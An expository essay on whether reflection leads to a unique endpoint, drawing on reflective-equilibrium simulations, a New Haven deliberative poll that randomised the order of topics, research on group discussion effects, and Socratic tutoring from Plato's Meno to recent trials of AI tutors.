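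A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. If the centre is YYY and the tolerance is one feature in three, the rule covers YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY. Moving the centre changes the principle itself, while changing the tolerance makes it stricter or looser. With five features there are 32 possible centres and four useful tolerances, so there are 128 different rules, not counting those that cover every case or none. Two reasoners choosing at random would pick the same rule once in 128 times.

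Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them. She takes a case and compares it with her rule. If she has no intuition about it, or her intuition agrees with the rule, she classifies the case as the rule implies and moves on. If they clash, she has four options:

- ignore the intuition and follow the rule;
- postpone the case;
- move the centre of the rule just far enough to fit the intuition;
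- change the tolerance just enough to fit the intuition.

Reasoners differ in which option they favour. Some, for example, move the centre 94 per cent of the time and use each of the other options 2 per cent of the time, while others choose at random.

A reasoner is in reflective equilibrium once she has classified all 32 cases in line with her rule. Two restrictions ensure that every reasoner gets there in every run. She may not change her rule in a way that would overturn a verdict she has already given, and she no longer has an intuition about a case she has postponed, so her rule decides it when it comes up again.

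### Two orders, two endpoints

A small example with three features shows how the order of cases can matter under these restrictions. The nurse starts with the rule that she must help whenever a case matches the drowning child on at least two features, and she deals with clashes by changing the tolerance. She has intuitions about two cases. She feels she must help the child overseas who needs the expensive operation (YNN), but she feels no duty to send a cheap present to an acquaintance overseas who would enjoy it (NYN). Each case matches the drowning child on only one feature.

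If she considers the operation first, her intuition clashes with her rule. She loosens the rule so that one matching feature is enough, and concludes that she must pay. But the looser rule also covers the present. She could exclude the present only by tightening the rule again, which would reverse her conclusion about the operation, so she gives up her intuition about the present and concludes that she must send it too.

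If she considers the present first, her rule and her intuition agree that she has no duty to send it. When she comes to the operation, she would like to loosen the rule, but a looser rule would also require her to send the present, and she has already decided that she has no duty to do that. So she gives up her intuition about the child and concludes that she need not pay for the operation.

Both endpoints are coherent. One combines a loose rule with a duty in both cases, and the other a strict rule with no duty in either. The nurse started with the same rule and intuitions and handled clashes the same way each time, yet the two endpoints give opposite verdicts on both cases.

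She could have kept both intuitions by choosing a different central case. If it were a costly rescue of somebody nearby (YNY), the operation would share two features with it and the present would share none. The resulting principle is odd, because it counts the low cost of helping against a duty to help. Still, it is a third coherent endpoint, and she would not discover it by checking that her rule fits her verdicts.

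### How many endpoints ten reasoners reached

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten reasoners who never communicated, so a group could end with one shared equilibrium or as many as ten separate ones. They varied whether the members began with the same rule, saw the cases in the same order, favoured the same response to clashes, and agreed on which features mattered most. They also varied the proportion of cases that came with intuitions, from 2 to 100 per cent.

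Groups whose members started with different rules finished with close to ten equilibria on average, so hardly anyone agreed with anyone else. Averaged over the other conditions, the best result for these groups was worse than any result for groups that shared a starting rule.

Members of a group that started with the same rule soon diverged if they had many intuitions. Each intuition may clash with the rule, and each clash forces a choice that affects how the reasoner can respond to later cases. In every condition, more intuitions meant more equilibria. Groups with few intuitions agreed largely because their members had little reason to abandon the rule they started with.

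Reasoners who mostly changed a rule's tolerance diverged less than those who mostly moved its centre, because a rule can only become stricter or looser, while its centre can move in five directions. However, some who mostly changed the tolerance started with a strict rule, met a series of cases they were inclined to reject, and tightened the rule until it covered nothing, not even its central case.

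Groups did well when their members shared the same starting rule, favoured response, ranking of features, proportion of cases with intuitions, and order of cases. Even then, reasoners who chose their responses at random did worse than those who mostly stuck to one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people met all these conditions. They also tried organising the intuitions around a necessary feature, so that no case without it could seem intuitively acceptable. This helped only when about a tenth of the cases or fewer came with intuitions.

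Baumgaertner and Lassiter also applied a looser test of agreement, which allowed the centres of two rules to differ on two of the five features. The final rules in a group failed even this test more often than not, including in groups that shared both a starting rule and an order of cases.

Kelly and McGrath attributed disagreement between careful reasoners to their different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that reasoners with the same starting principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases can still diverge. For example, twins might agree about everything until they reach a case where their principle conflicts with their intuition. If one ignores the intuition and the other revises the principle, both have followed the method correctly, but they bring different principles to the next case and may diverge further.

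This argument relies on chance. A reasoner who always adjusted the tolerance, and saw the same cases in the same order, would end in the same place every time. The simulated reasoners diverge because they occasionally pick a different response, or choose at random between two equally small changes to the centre that would both work. The result shows that the method, as philosophers describe it, leaves some choices open, and that people can diverge by making those choices differently without making any mistake. It does not show that identical people in identical circumstances would disagree.

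Intuitions also made some reasoners more coherent. Those who started with a very loose rule often accepted pairs of cases that differed on every feature, which is the closest thing to incoherence in the model. With more intuitions, they did this less often, but as a group they reached a larger number of different endpoints.

### A model with every case in view

The trouble may come from seeing the cases one at a time. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model in which the reasoner has every relevant sentence from the start, along with the arguments that connect them, so there is no order of cases to affect her.

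She has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. She chooses the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. What counts as best depends on a score with three parts. Account measures how closely the implications of the theory match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a great deal. Faithfulness measures how far she has kept the commitments she began with. The overall score is

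score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to one. In the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops, because there are finitely many positions and every change improves the score. But it can stop in different places. One of their examples has two principles, P and Q, and five judgments, A to E. P implies A, B and C and rules out D. Q implies C, D and E and rules out B. The reasoner starts by accepting all five judgments, which are consistent but which neither principle can fully explain.

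If she settles on P, she keeps A, B and C, rejects D and drops E. If she settles on Q, she keeps C, D and E, rejects B and drops A. Either way, a single principle implies everything she accepts and nothing else, so account and systematicity are both perfect. She has given up two initial commitments in a pool of seven sentences, which makes faithfulness 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.92. Both endpoints therefore score 0.99, the highest score of any position. The program breaks such ties at random. If she had started by rejecting D, only the endpoint with P would remain.

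People could also diverge because they weight the three aims differently. Beisbart and colleagues point out that earlier writers had said little about how to trade these aims off, and that one option is to let each person decide. Two people with identical commitments could then reach different equilibria because one cares more about simplicity.

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) summarises a simulation study in which Freivogel tested how common such ties are in the model. Freivogel used 26,000 random starting points, each with seven sentences and their negations. Just over half of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning a position with the highest possible score and a perfect match between theory and commitments. Of those starting points, 77 per cent led to exactly one full equilibrium and 23 per cent to more than one.

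Reasoners with different starting points usually finished in different places. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had only one full equilibrium available, and the two equilibria were the same in 27 per cent of pairs. Reflection still reduced disagreement. In a wider comparison, 7 per cent of pairs held compatible views at the start and 31 per cent did at the end. Their views also became slightly more similar on average, although pairs that began further apart tended to finish further apart.

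Freivogel tried every possible set of initial commitments in 30 different networks of arguments. In a typical network, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 distinct equilibria, so reflection had ruled out most positions. Yet in all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. Freivogel concludes that several positions can be equally justified, but that this is far from "anything goes".

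Richard Lohse adapted the model to a question from Rawls's later work: how could citizens with different moral doctrines come to accept the same conception of justice? Lohse's simulated citizens change one sentence at a time, which is closer to what people can manage. On average, 35 per cent of them came to accept the conception. When all four available doctrines implied it, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. Whether people agree on a conclusion thus depends heavily on how many of their doctrines imply it.

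### What the models can show about people

These simulations show that a person can follow the method without error and reach one of several coherent endpoints. They provide little evidence about how often real people do so. Freivogel's percentages describe randomly generated arguments with no subject matter, and real arguments about charity or punishment may allow more or fewer ties. Freivogel expects more, because a realistic topic involves far more than seven sentences.

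The results also depend on the modeller's choices. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they chose simplifications that make equilibrium easier to reach, so that if their idealised reasoners fail to agree, real people are unlikely to do better. That is persuasive about whether each person reaches an equilibrium, but less so about whether people reach the same one. The ban on overturning earlier verdicts helps a reasoner finish, but it also gives the earliest cases a lasting influence. Goodman's procedure has no such ban, so the nurse could go back and weigh the operation against the present, and the order in which she met them might stop mattering. But if she changed only the tolerance, she would still have to give up one of the two intuitions, and coherence would not determine which.

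In both original models, the reasoners don't argue with one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would bring their reasoners together, much as judges follow precedent and students learn from a teacher the usual verdict on a thought experiment. They tested this in a later model where reasoners treat one another's verdicts as precedents. Brun and colleagues report that groups with more connections were more likely to agree on a principle. But when a group follows precedent, the principle its members agree on may still depend on which case someone happened to decide first.

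Disagreement might also change what people reflect on. The philosopher Folke Tersman argues that when equally competent people dispute a judgment, nobody should use it as a starting point. This would remove one source of radical divergence. But Tersman concedes that it would also leave people with fewer judgments to work from and make ties between rival equilibria more likely.

Whatever their limits, the models show that reaching a coherent endpoint is no evidence that it was the only one available. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, all the reasoners end up coherent, both in groups that reach a single equilibrium and in groups that reach ten. So someone who has worked hard to fit her principles to her judgments cannot infer from their coherence that reflection was bound to lead her to them. For the same reason, a theory of idealised values cannot pick out a unique set of values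 just by requiring them to be coherent.

Reflecting more widely can rule out some endpoints. Freivogel discusses a roulette player who bets on 23 because it has not come up in a long time, and who holds the general principle that such numbers are due. The bet and the principle fit each other perfectly until the player learns some probability theory. But wider reflection rules out only endpoints that clash with something else the person accepts, so more than one may remain.

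To find out whether she had alternatives, the nurse would have to look for them, for example by starting again with the other case or trying to construct a rival principle that fits equally well. A computer can search all 2,187 possible positions on seven sentences. There are about 3.5 billion possible positions on twenty sentences, so if she finds no rival, she may not have looked far enough.

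## A deliberative poll in New Haven that randomised the order of topics

In March 2002, 132 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing two local issues with strangers and experts. Researchers randomly assigned which issue each person discussed first. Unlike the simulated reasoners, these people talked to one another, and they had far longer than the minute or two the philosophers spent on each case. The researchers wanted to know how much of the change in people's opinions came from the discussion itself, but their figures also show roughly whether the two orders led to the same place.

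### Opinions people would hold if they knew more

The weekend was a deliberative poll, which tries to find out what people would think if they knew more and had thought harder. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal. At the event they talk in small, randomly assigned groups, with a moderator who tries to make sure that every argument in the briefing is discussed. They also question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same questions as at the start, without being asked to reach agreement.

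In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the view a person would hold on an issue with unlimited information and reflection a full-consideration attitude. They take this, by definition, to be the view that best fits the person's values and interests. The idea closely resembles idealised values, but it concerns policies and uses the person's values as the standard. They concede that nobody can observe such an attitude, and say they only need to assume it exists.

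The assumption gives each person exactly one such attitude on each issue, so Carlsmith's worry that idealised values might depend on the order of reflection applies to it too. An order effect over one weekend would not prove that order matters under unlimited reflection, but if order made no difference, the assumption would be somewhat more plausible.

### Two issues in two orders

The issues were the regional airport and the taxes paid by new businesses. On the airport, residents could favour keeping passenger flights as they were, expanding them or ending them. On taxes, they could favour letting each town keep all the revenue from new businesses, having towns seek a voluntary agreement to share some of it with their neighbours, offering state incentives for sharing, or having the state require it.

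As Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues explain in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, the organisers interviewed 1,032 people, and about one in eight attended. They randomly divided the participants into 16 small groups, then randomly assigned each group an order of topics. Eight groups (64 people) discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight (68 people) did the reverse. On Sunday morning everyone returned to both topics and questioned local and state officials. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the weekend, on paper after the first session, and again at the end.

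Farrar and colleagues combined the answers into three indices that run from −1 to 1. The airport index is support for expanding flights minus support for ending them. The other two start with the average support for the two optional forms of sharing (voluntary agreements and state incentives). One then subtracts support for local control, and the other subtracts support for compulsory sharing. A difference of 0.1 on these indices equals five points on a 0–100 scale.

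| Index | Topic discussed first | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding flights over ending them | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
| Optional sharing over local control | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| | Revenue sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Optional sharing over compulsory sharing | Airport | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.432 |
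| | Revenue sharing | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.342 |

### Did both orders lead to the same place?

After the first session, the two halves of the sample were 0.246 apart on revenue sharing versus local control. The people who had just discussed the subject had moved 0.313 towards sharing, while those who had spent the morning on the airport had hardly moved. (The preprint's text swaps the two labels, but its table has them right.) The researchers were looking for this gap because it showed that the discussion had changed people's minds and the briefing materials alone had not. The gap is what Horne and Livengood call an updating effect, not an order effect on anyone's final view, because only one half had heard the arguments by then.

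By Sunday afternoon everyone had discussed both topics, and the gap had shrunk to 0.018, less than one point on a 100-point scale. This apparent convergence was partly luck. The two halves had started 0.079 apart in the opposite direction, so those who discussed revenue sharing first had further to move, and they moved 0.403 in total, against 0.307 for the others. The difference between these changes is 0.096, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance alone, is about 0.09.

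On the airport, by contrast, the gap between the halves grew from 0.077 at the start to 0.161 at the midpoint and 0.190 at the end. Support for expanding flights fell by 0.164 among those who discussed the airport first (standard error 0.078) and by 0.051 among the rest (standard error 0.072). The difference is about 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the data are compatible with no order effect, but also with one of around 0.3, or 15 points on a 100-point scale. On optional versus compulsory sharing, the gap grew from 0.012 to 0.090, and the difference in total change, 0.078, is again little more than its standard error of 0.065.

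Farrar and colleagues did not compare total change in this way. The calculation uses only their published averages and standard errors, and it treats participants as independent, although members of each small group spent the weekend listening to one another. The organisers assigned whole groups to an order, but the trial's entry in a public registry, Farrar's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* (2016), lists no clusters. If just a tenth of the variation in people's changes lay between groups, the standard errors would be nearly a third larger.

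One clearer sign of convergence is that the majority's favourite changed in the same way whichever order people followed. In both halves, state incentives would have won a head-to-head vote against each of the other options at the start, and voluntary agreements would have done so at the end. Each half switched in the period when it discussed revenue sharing. Two groups can share a favourite, though, and still differ in their average opinions.

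The order of topics also affected how much people learned. On two factual questions about revenue sharing, those who discussed the topic first got 67 per cent of answers right at the end, and those who discussed it second got 52 per cent. The two groups still reached nearly the same average view on local control, which suggests that people can agree on a conclusion without having taken in the same reasons, though two questions are a weak test of knowledge.

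The Sunday session, in which everyone went back over both topics, may have closed the gap on local control. An assistant that returned to the nurse's first topic before she decided would be doing something similar. But the airport-first groups had already discussed revenue sharing on Saturday afternoon, and that might have been enough. No one surveyed the participants on Saturday evening, and no group skipped Sunday, so the effect of the Sunday session is unknown.

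### Why the airport was different

Airport expansion was already a familiar issue. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on it and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had firmer views on the airport as a result, and that most of the change on that issue came from reading the briefing and talking to friends and family before the weekend. Those who discussed the airport second had already shifted somewhat by Saturday lunchtime, and discussing it did not move them any further. If this explanation is right, the order of the sessions could have had little effect on views about the airport, and much of the final gap on that issue is probably due to chance.

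The published version of the study, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), reports a similar pattern across seven deliberative polls. Average opinions moved less when participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61). A small order effect on a familiar topic may therefore only mean that people had made up their minds long before the poll.

The New Haven poll was also a weak test of whether order matters, because it varied only the order of topics. Each session covered both sides of one topic, so nobody heard all the arguments for sharing revenue in the morning and all the arguments against it in the afternoon. The two topics were somewhat related, since both concerned cooperation between towns, and Farrar and colleagues wonder whether discussing revenue sharing might prepare people better for discussing the airport than the reverse. But there was little reason to expect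 people's views on the airport to depend heavily on which topic came first. The order of opposing arguments on a single question, which moved the halfway mover by 25 points, could matter much more.

### The people in the room

Chance also decided whom each participant talked to, and a different group would have raised different points. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* that the make-up of a group has a large and predictable effect. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to finish with a more extreme version of the view they started with, which psychologists call group polarisation. For example, a group that mildly favours gun control will probably favour it strongly after discussing it.

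Sunstein gives three explanations. Members of a group that leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side. People who think they support gun control more strongly than most may take a stronger position when they find that everyone around them supports it just as strongly. And agreement makes people more confident, which tends to make their views more extreme. In a study of punitive damages by Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, 27 per cent of juries awarded at least as much as the highest award any member had favoured before the discussion.

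If this happened in every group, where a person ended up would depend heavily on which group she happened to join. Luskin and colleagues looked for it in 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave them 2,601 cases. They measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- homogenisation, in which the opinions within a group become less spread out;
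- polarisation, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale;
- domination, in which the average moves towards the initial views of the group's men, or of its richer or better-educated members.

None of the three was strong. Opinions became less spread out in 59.5 per cent of cases, but the average reduction was tiny, slightly smaller than if two people in a group of twenty had each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups polarised in only 45.4 per cent of cases and, on average, moved slightly away from the nearer extreme. They moved towards the views of their advantaged members slightly less than half the time. Individual participants' answers still changed by a fifth of the scale on average, although some of that change must be the ordinary noise of answering a question twice.

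Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments rather than seeking approval or deferring to others. The evidence counts against the idea that discussion always drives groups to extremes, but it is weaker evidence that the other people in a participant's group made no difference. Opposite movements cancel out in an average, so the average does not show whether groups with the same issue moved in the same direction, which matters more for path dependence. Luskin and colleagues leave the variation between groups as an open question.

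Sunstein's examples and the deliberative polls are less at odds than they seem. Sunstein's remedy for polarisation is to expose people to arguments they are not already inclined to accept, which deliberative polls do through mixed groups, balanced briefings and opposing experts. Luskin and colleagues add that many other forms of organised discussion have people reach a joint decision or vote in front of one another, which encourages them to conform. But Sunstein also sees a drawback to always mixing people, because members of low-status groups often stay quiet in mixed company and may need to develop their ideas among themselves.

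Randomised experiments give more direct evidence about the effect of companions. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three of them, which placed 3,128 Americans in 330 discussion groups in 2004 and 2005. The researchers formed the groups at random, so some had more people on one side of an issue than others did. The initial opinions in a group affected its members' later views on only 4 of 34 questions. If the researchers used the conventional 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results. Group size made no difference, nor did telling moderators to be more or less active. Announcing everyone's survey answers to the group also had no effect, so public statements of opinion may matter less than Luskin and colleagues suppose.

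Randomly formed groups seldom consist entirely of like-minded people, however, so these experiments mostly compared one mixture of views with another. They support the claim that it matters little which mixed group a person joins, but they provide little evidence about groups whose members already agree. Someone who reflects with a single AI assistant that tends to take her side may be more like a member of a group that already agrees.

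In these experiments, people discussed either the economy or national security in the morning and the other topic in the afternoon, with a survey in between. If the researchers randomised the order, their data could support the same comparison as in New Haven, with more than twenty times as many people.

### Reshuffled opinions

Averages and spreads can hide what happens to individuals. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what they call opinion mixing, the extent to which discussion changes the order of participants from most to least in favour of a proposal. Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of participants before and after discussion. It is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. If everyone in a group moved halfway towards the same position, the gaps between them would halve, but their order would stay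 the same and τ would be 1.

They applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll, on harassment in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. In both, a control group answered the survey twice without briefing or discussion. In 2022, the typical τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 in the control group, and it was lower among the deliberators on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023, the figures were 0.327 and 0.385, and τ was lower among the deliberators on 41 of 44 questions.

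Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together towards the middle. The effect is consistent but small next to the noise. In the control group, where nobody discussed anything, τ was 0.296, which means that about 35 per cent of pairs swapped places. Deliberation raised this to about 38 per cent. Without a control group, researchers could easily credit deliberation with changes that would have happened anyway.

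Reshuffling also has more than one possible cause. People may have thought again, so that their starting points mattered somewhat less. Or each small group may have pulled its members in a slightly different direction, which would also reshuffle the overall ranking but would make each person's endpoint depend more on the group she had joined. Kendall's τ for the whole sample cannot distinguish these explanations.

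In 2022, members of the control group only answered the survey twice, yet their opinions became slightly less spread out on all but two of the 71 questions. Among people who deliberated, opinions became more spread out on 28 questions. So answering twice may be enough to explain the slight homogenisation in the 21 earlier polls, and discussion can leave people further apart.

A third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, provides some evidence that what people hear in a group matters. Goyal and colleagues used AI models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups on support for a proposal, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), and on how well speakers justified their views. Groups whose statements averaged one point higher on support shifted 1.6 points more towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples,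 but new ideas made no detectable difference.

Participants might have voiced changes of mind they had already made while reading the briefing, but that is less likely to explain why people who said nothing about a proposal also shifted, by 1.19 points, in line with what others in their group said. This is still a correlation, and something else the group had in common might explain it. The result is consistent with the earlier experiments on group composition, because what people say depends only partly on the opinions they arrived with. Two groups with the same mix of views could finish in different places because someone in one group happened to think of a good example.

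### After the weekend

The New Haven participants gave their last answers just before going home, and another deliberative poll shows how much that timing can matter. *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019, and Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed them for more than a year in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*. Over the weekend, the average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and their overall change was no longer clearly different from that of a control group.

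People's starting points therefore had less influence by the end of the weekend, but most of that influence later returned. An order effect might fade in the same way, or people who agreed at the end of a weekend might come to disagree again. Some effects did last. A year later, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, against about 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement.

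They argue that a deliberative poll is still useful advice to governments even if participants later return to their old opinions, because the advice comes from people who have the arguments fresh in their minds. That is reasonable for a public consultation, but it is less helpful to someone trying to work out what she values. She has to decide whether the view she held on Sunday afternoon should count for more than the one she has held since.

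### From policies to values

Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation could change people's policy opinions in two ways. People may see more clearly which policies serve the values and interests they already have, or they may give their values different weights, perhaps by caring more about the wider public. To tell these apart, they describe looking at how well facts such as income predict people's opinions. Prediction should become easier if people mainly get better at pursuing their existing interests, but it may become harder if they mainly change what they care about.

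The distinction affects how much we can learn about moral reflection from New Haven. Participants' score on eight factual questions rose from 37 to 59 per cent over the weekend. People who learn the same facts in different orders have good reason to reach the same view, just as two independent pieces of evidence give the same result in either order under Bayes' rule. Reflection on values also involves facts, such as how much good a donation would do, but once the nurse knows this, she still has to decide how much strangers matter compared with her own children, and no briefing can supply the answer. Convergence on policy may therefore overstate how far people would converge on values.

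Many moral convictions are older and firmer than opinions about an airport, so a conversation may barely move them, whatever its order. Other moral questions are as new to people as revenue sharing was to New Haven residents, and there the first discussion may have a large effect. The nurse may have firm views about what she owes her children but may never have considered whether she should give away a tenth of her income.

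The idea of a full-consideration attitude is also harder to apply to values. When a person changes her mind about a policy, her values and interests are the standard for judging whether she moved in the right direction. If the discussion changes her values, that standard changes too. If a resident came to care more about neighbouring towns over the weekend, supporting revenue sharing might be right by her new values but wrong by her old ones.

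## Socratic tutoring, from Plato's geometry lesson to AI tutors

The New Haven participants read briefing papers and heard from neighbours and from experts who disagreed with one another. Someone who reflects with an AI system has only one partner, which often chooses the next question. Asking questions may seem the safest way for the AI to help, because the person supplies her own answers. Teachers call this the Socratic method, and its classic example is a geometry lesson that Plato wrote down about 2,400 years ago.

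### The lesson in the *Meno*

Socrates wants to show his friend Meno that learning is a kind of recollection. He calls over a boy enslaved in Meno's house, who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with sides two feet long. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. In *Extract from Meno Dialogue*, Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, the boy answers that they will clearly be twice as long. Socrates has him work out that a four-foot side gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know.

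So far, Socrates' questions have only exposed mistakes. Next he puts four copies of the original square together to make a larger one, and asks whether a line "reaching from corner to corner" cuts each of them in half. The boy agrees. Four such lines enclose a tilted square made of four halves of two square feet each, so its area is eight square feet. Socrates leads the boy through the count and asks whether he will affirm that "the double space is the square of the diagonal". The boy says he certainly will.

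Socrates tells Meno that all the answers came out of the boy's own head. This is partly true, because the boy did the arithmetic and could see for himself that the area was eight. But the two lengths he proposed himself were both wrong, and the diagonal, which solves the problem, first appears in a question from Socrates, who chose it because he already knew the answer. If Socrates had asked about a line parallel to the sides instead, the boy could have agreed just as readily and got no further.

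Socrates himself says the boy's new ideas have only been "stirred up in him, as in a dream", and that the boy would need to face the same questions in different forms before he had real knowledge.

### Fifty-eight modern pupils

In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) gave Plato's geometry lesson to people in Argentina, in an almost literal Spanish version. *¿Qué podemos aprender hoy de experimentar con el diálogo socrático*, the team's account in Spanish by Pezzatti, Battro and colleagues, describes a script of 50 questions and a sample of 37 adults and 21 adolescents. The experimenter skipped the questions about a mistake if the participant had not made it.

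On average, participants' answers matched the boy's 93.7 per cent of the time. On 28 of the 50 questions, every participant gave the same answer as the boy. Most questions needed only a yes or a no, so some of this agreement is unsurprising, but participants also repeated his mistakes. When the experimenter first asked for the length of the new side, 55 per cent said it would be double and 41 per cent answered correctly.

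After about 15 minutes, the experimenter showed each participant a square of a different size and asked them to double it. Of the adolescents, 57.1 per cent failed, as did 32.4 per cent of the adults. In total, 24 of the 58 participants failed, though all of them had just followed the argument to its end. Battro (2012), in *Neurosciences and the human person*, concludes that the Socratic method on its own has "a low pedagogical efficiency", and mentions similar results from students in Shanghai.

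The lesson may have taught even fewer people than these figures suggest. Twenty-four participants gave the right length when first asked. If all of them also solved the new square, then only 10 of the other 34 did. Differences in prior knowledge probably also explain why the people who followed the script most closely did worst on the new square. They had made the boy's mistakes, so they probably knew less geometry to begin with, and their results don't show that close guidance harmed them.

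A later classroom experiment had the control group that the first study lacked. Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, gave a 40-minute version of the lesson to 41 teenagers at a science camp, while 40 teenagers at a second camp did a quiet activity. Nobody in the taught group gave the right answer the first two times the question came up. Afterwards, 57 per cent of the taught students in the analysis could double a new square, compared with none of the control group. Those who succeeded also solved 63 per cent of further problems that called for the diagonal, while those who failed did little better than the control group, which solved 11 per cent.

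The analysis left out nine teenagers who could not answer the lesson's last question. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to a little over 40 per cent. But Goldin and colleagues point out that 78 per cent of the class would have passed if the examination had stopped at the end of the lesson.

The gap between those two figures shows why agreement is poor evidence of understanding. A pupil can agree to each small step because it is obviously true, without seeing why the steps come in that order or what they show together. Educational researchers therefore test for transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. On the new square, no questioner draws the diagonal, so a pupil who only agreed to each step gets stuck.

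A law teacher's blog post, *socratic method tested* (2011), objects that a single lesson without practice is a weak test of the method. Socrates could have come back the next day with another square. The objection is fair and agrees with what Socrates says about the boy. But someone may well talk through a moral question with an assistant only once, and then act on the result.

Some participants in the replication knew the geometry and some did not, and they took different branches through the script, but the script led them all to the diagonal. Similarly, if people with different moral views all reached the same conclusion after talking to one assistant, that might be because careful thought leads there or because the assistant's questions led them there.

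### AI tutors that know the answer

Many AI tutors now use Socrates' method. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a randomised trial that taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as how a fixed length of fence limits the size of a yard. After each attempt, some participants saw only the correct equation, while others also read either a general explanation or one that an AI model adapted to their mistake. The rest talked to an AI tutor that had the correct equation but was told to withhold it and ask guiding questions.

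One participant, asked to allow for a ten-foot gate, removed a whole side of the yard from the equation. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, and the participant promptly subtracted ten. The tutor's question contained most of the answer, as did the line from corner to corner in Plato's geometry lesson.

The tutor led participants to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64 per cent). On an unaided test straight afterwards, they scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practice problems than people who had read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant. The tutored participants had no advantage on two questions that went beyond the practised skills.

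Participants with the Socratic tutor also rated how well the session had prepared them 0.52 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations, although they scored only 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test. People who received any explanation or tutoring felt better prepared than people who saw only the correct answer, but did not reliably score higher. People's sense of having understood something is evidently a rough guide to whether they have. After a moral conversation, it may be the only guide they have, because there is no test to check it against.

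A trial in British schools shows a similar gap between success with help and success later. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were learning mathematics online. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. They then tried the question again, and later moved on to a new topic.

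| Help after a mistake | Right on second try | Right on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The AI tutor beat the written hint by almost 28 points on the second try and by 10 points on the next topic. Some of that drop is to be expected, because most of the chat had been about the old question, but judging the tutor by the second try alone would still overrate it. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

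Other trials have found less benefit. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld answers. The students learned no more than classmates who had a textbook and notes. A two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 American middle schools found small gains in test scores, similar to those from practising on the same website without the tutor.

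So AI tutors can teach by asking questions, with modest effects on what pupils later do alone. But in both newer trials the tutor was given the right answer. The LearnLM Team's model also received the pupil's exact mistake and an explanation of what usually causes it, and the team credits much of the model's success to having all this information. The team doubts that its results carry over well to subjects such as history and literature, which depend on interpretation.

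### Socrates without an answer

The geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, here in Lee Perlman's annotated translation, interrupts a longer conversation about what virtue is, a question Socrates says he cannot answer. The dialogue therefore also shows him questioning someone without knowing the answer himself.

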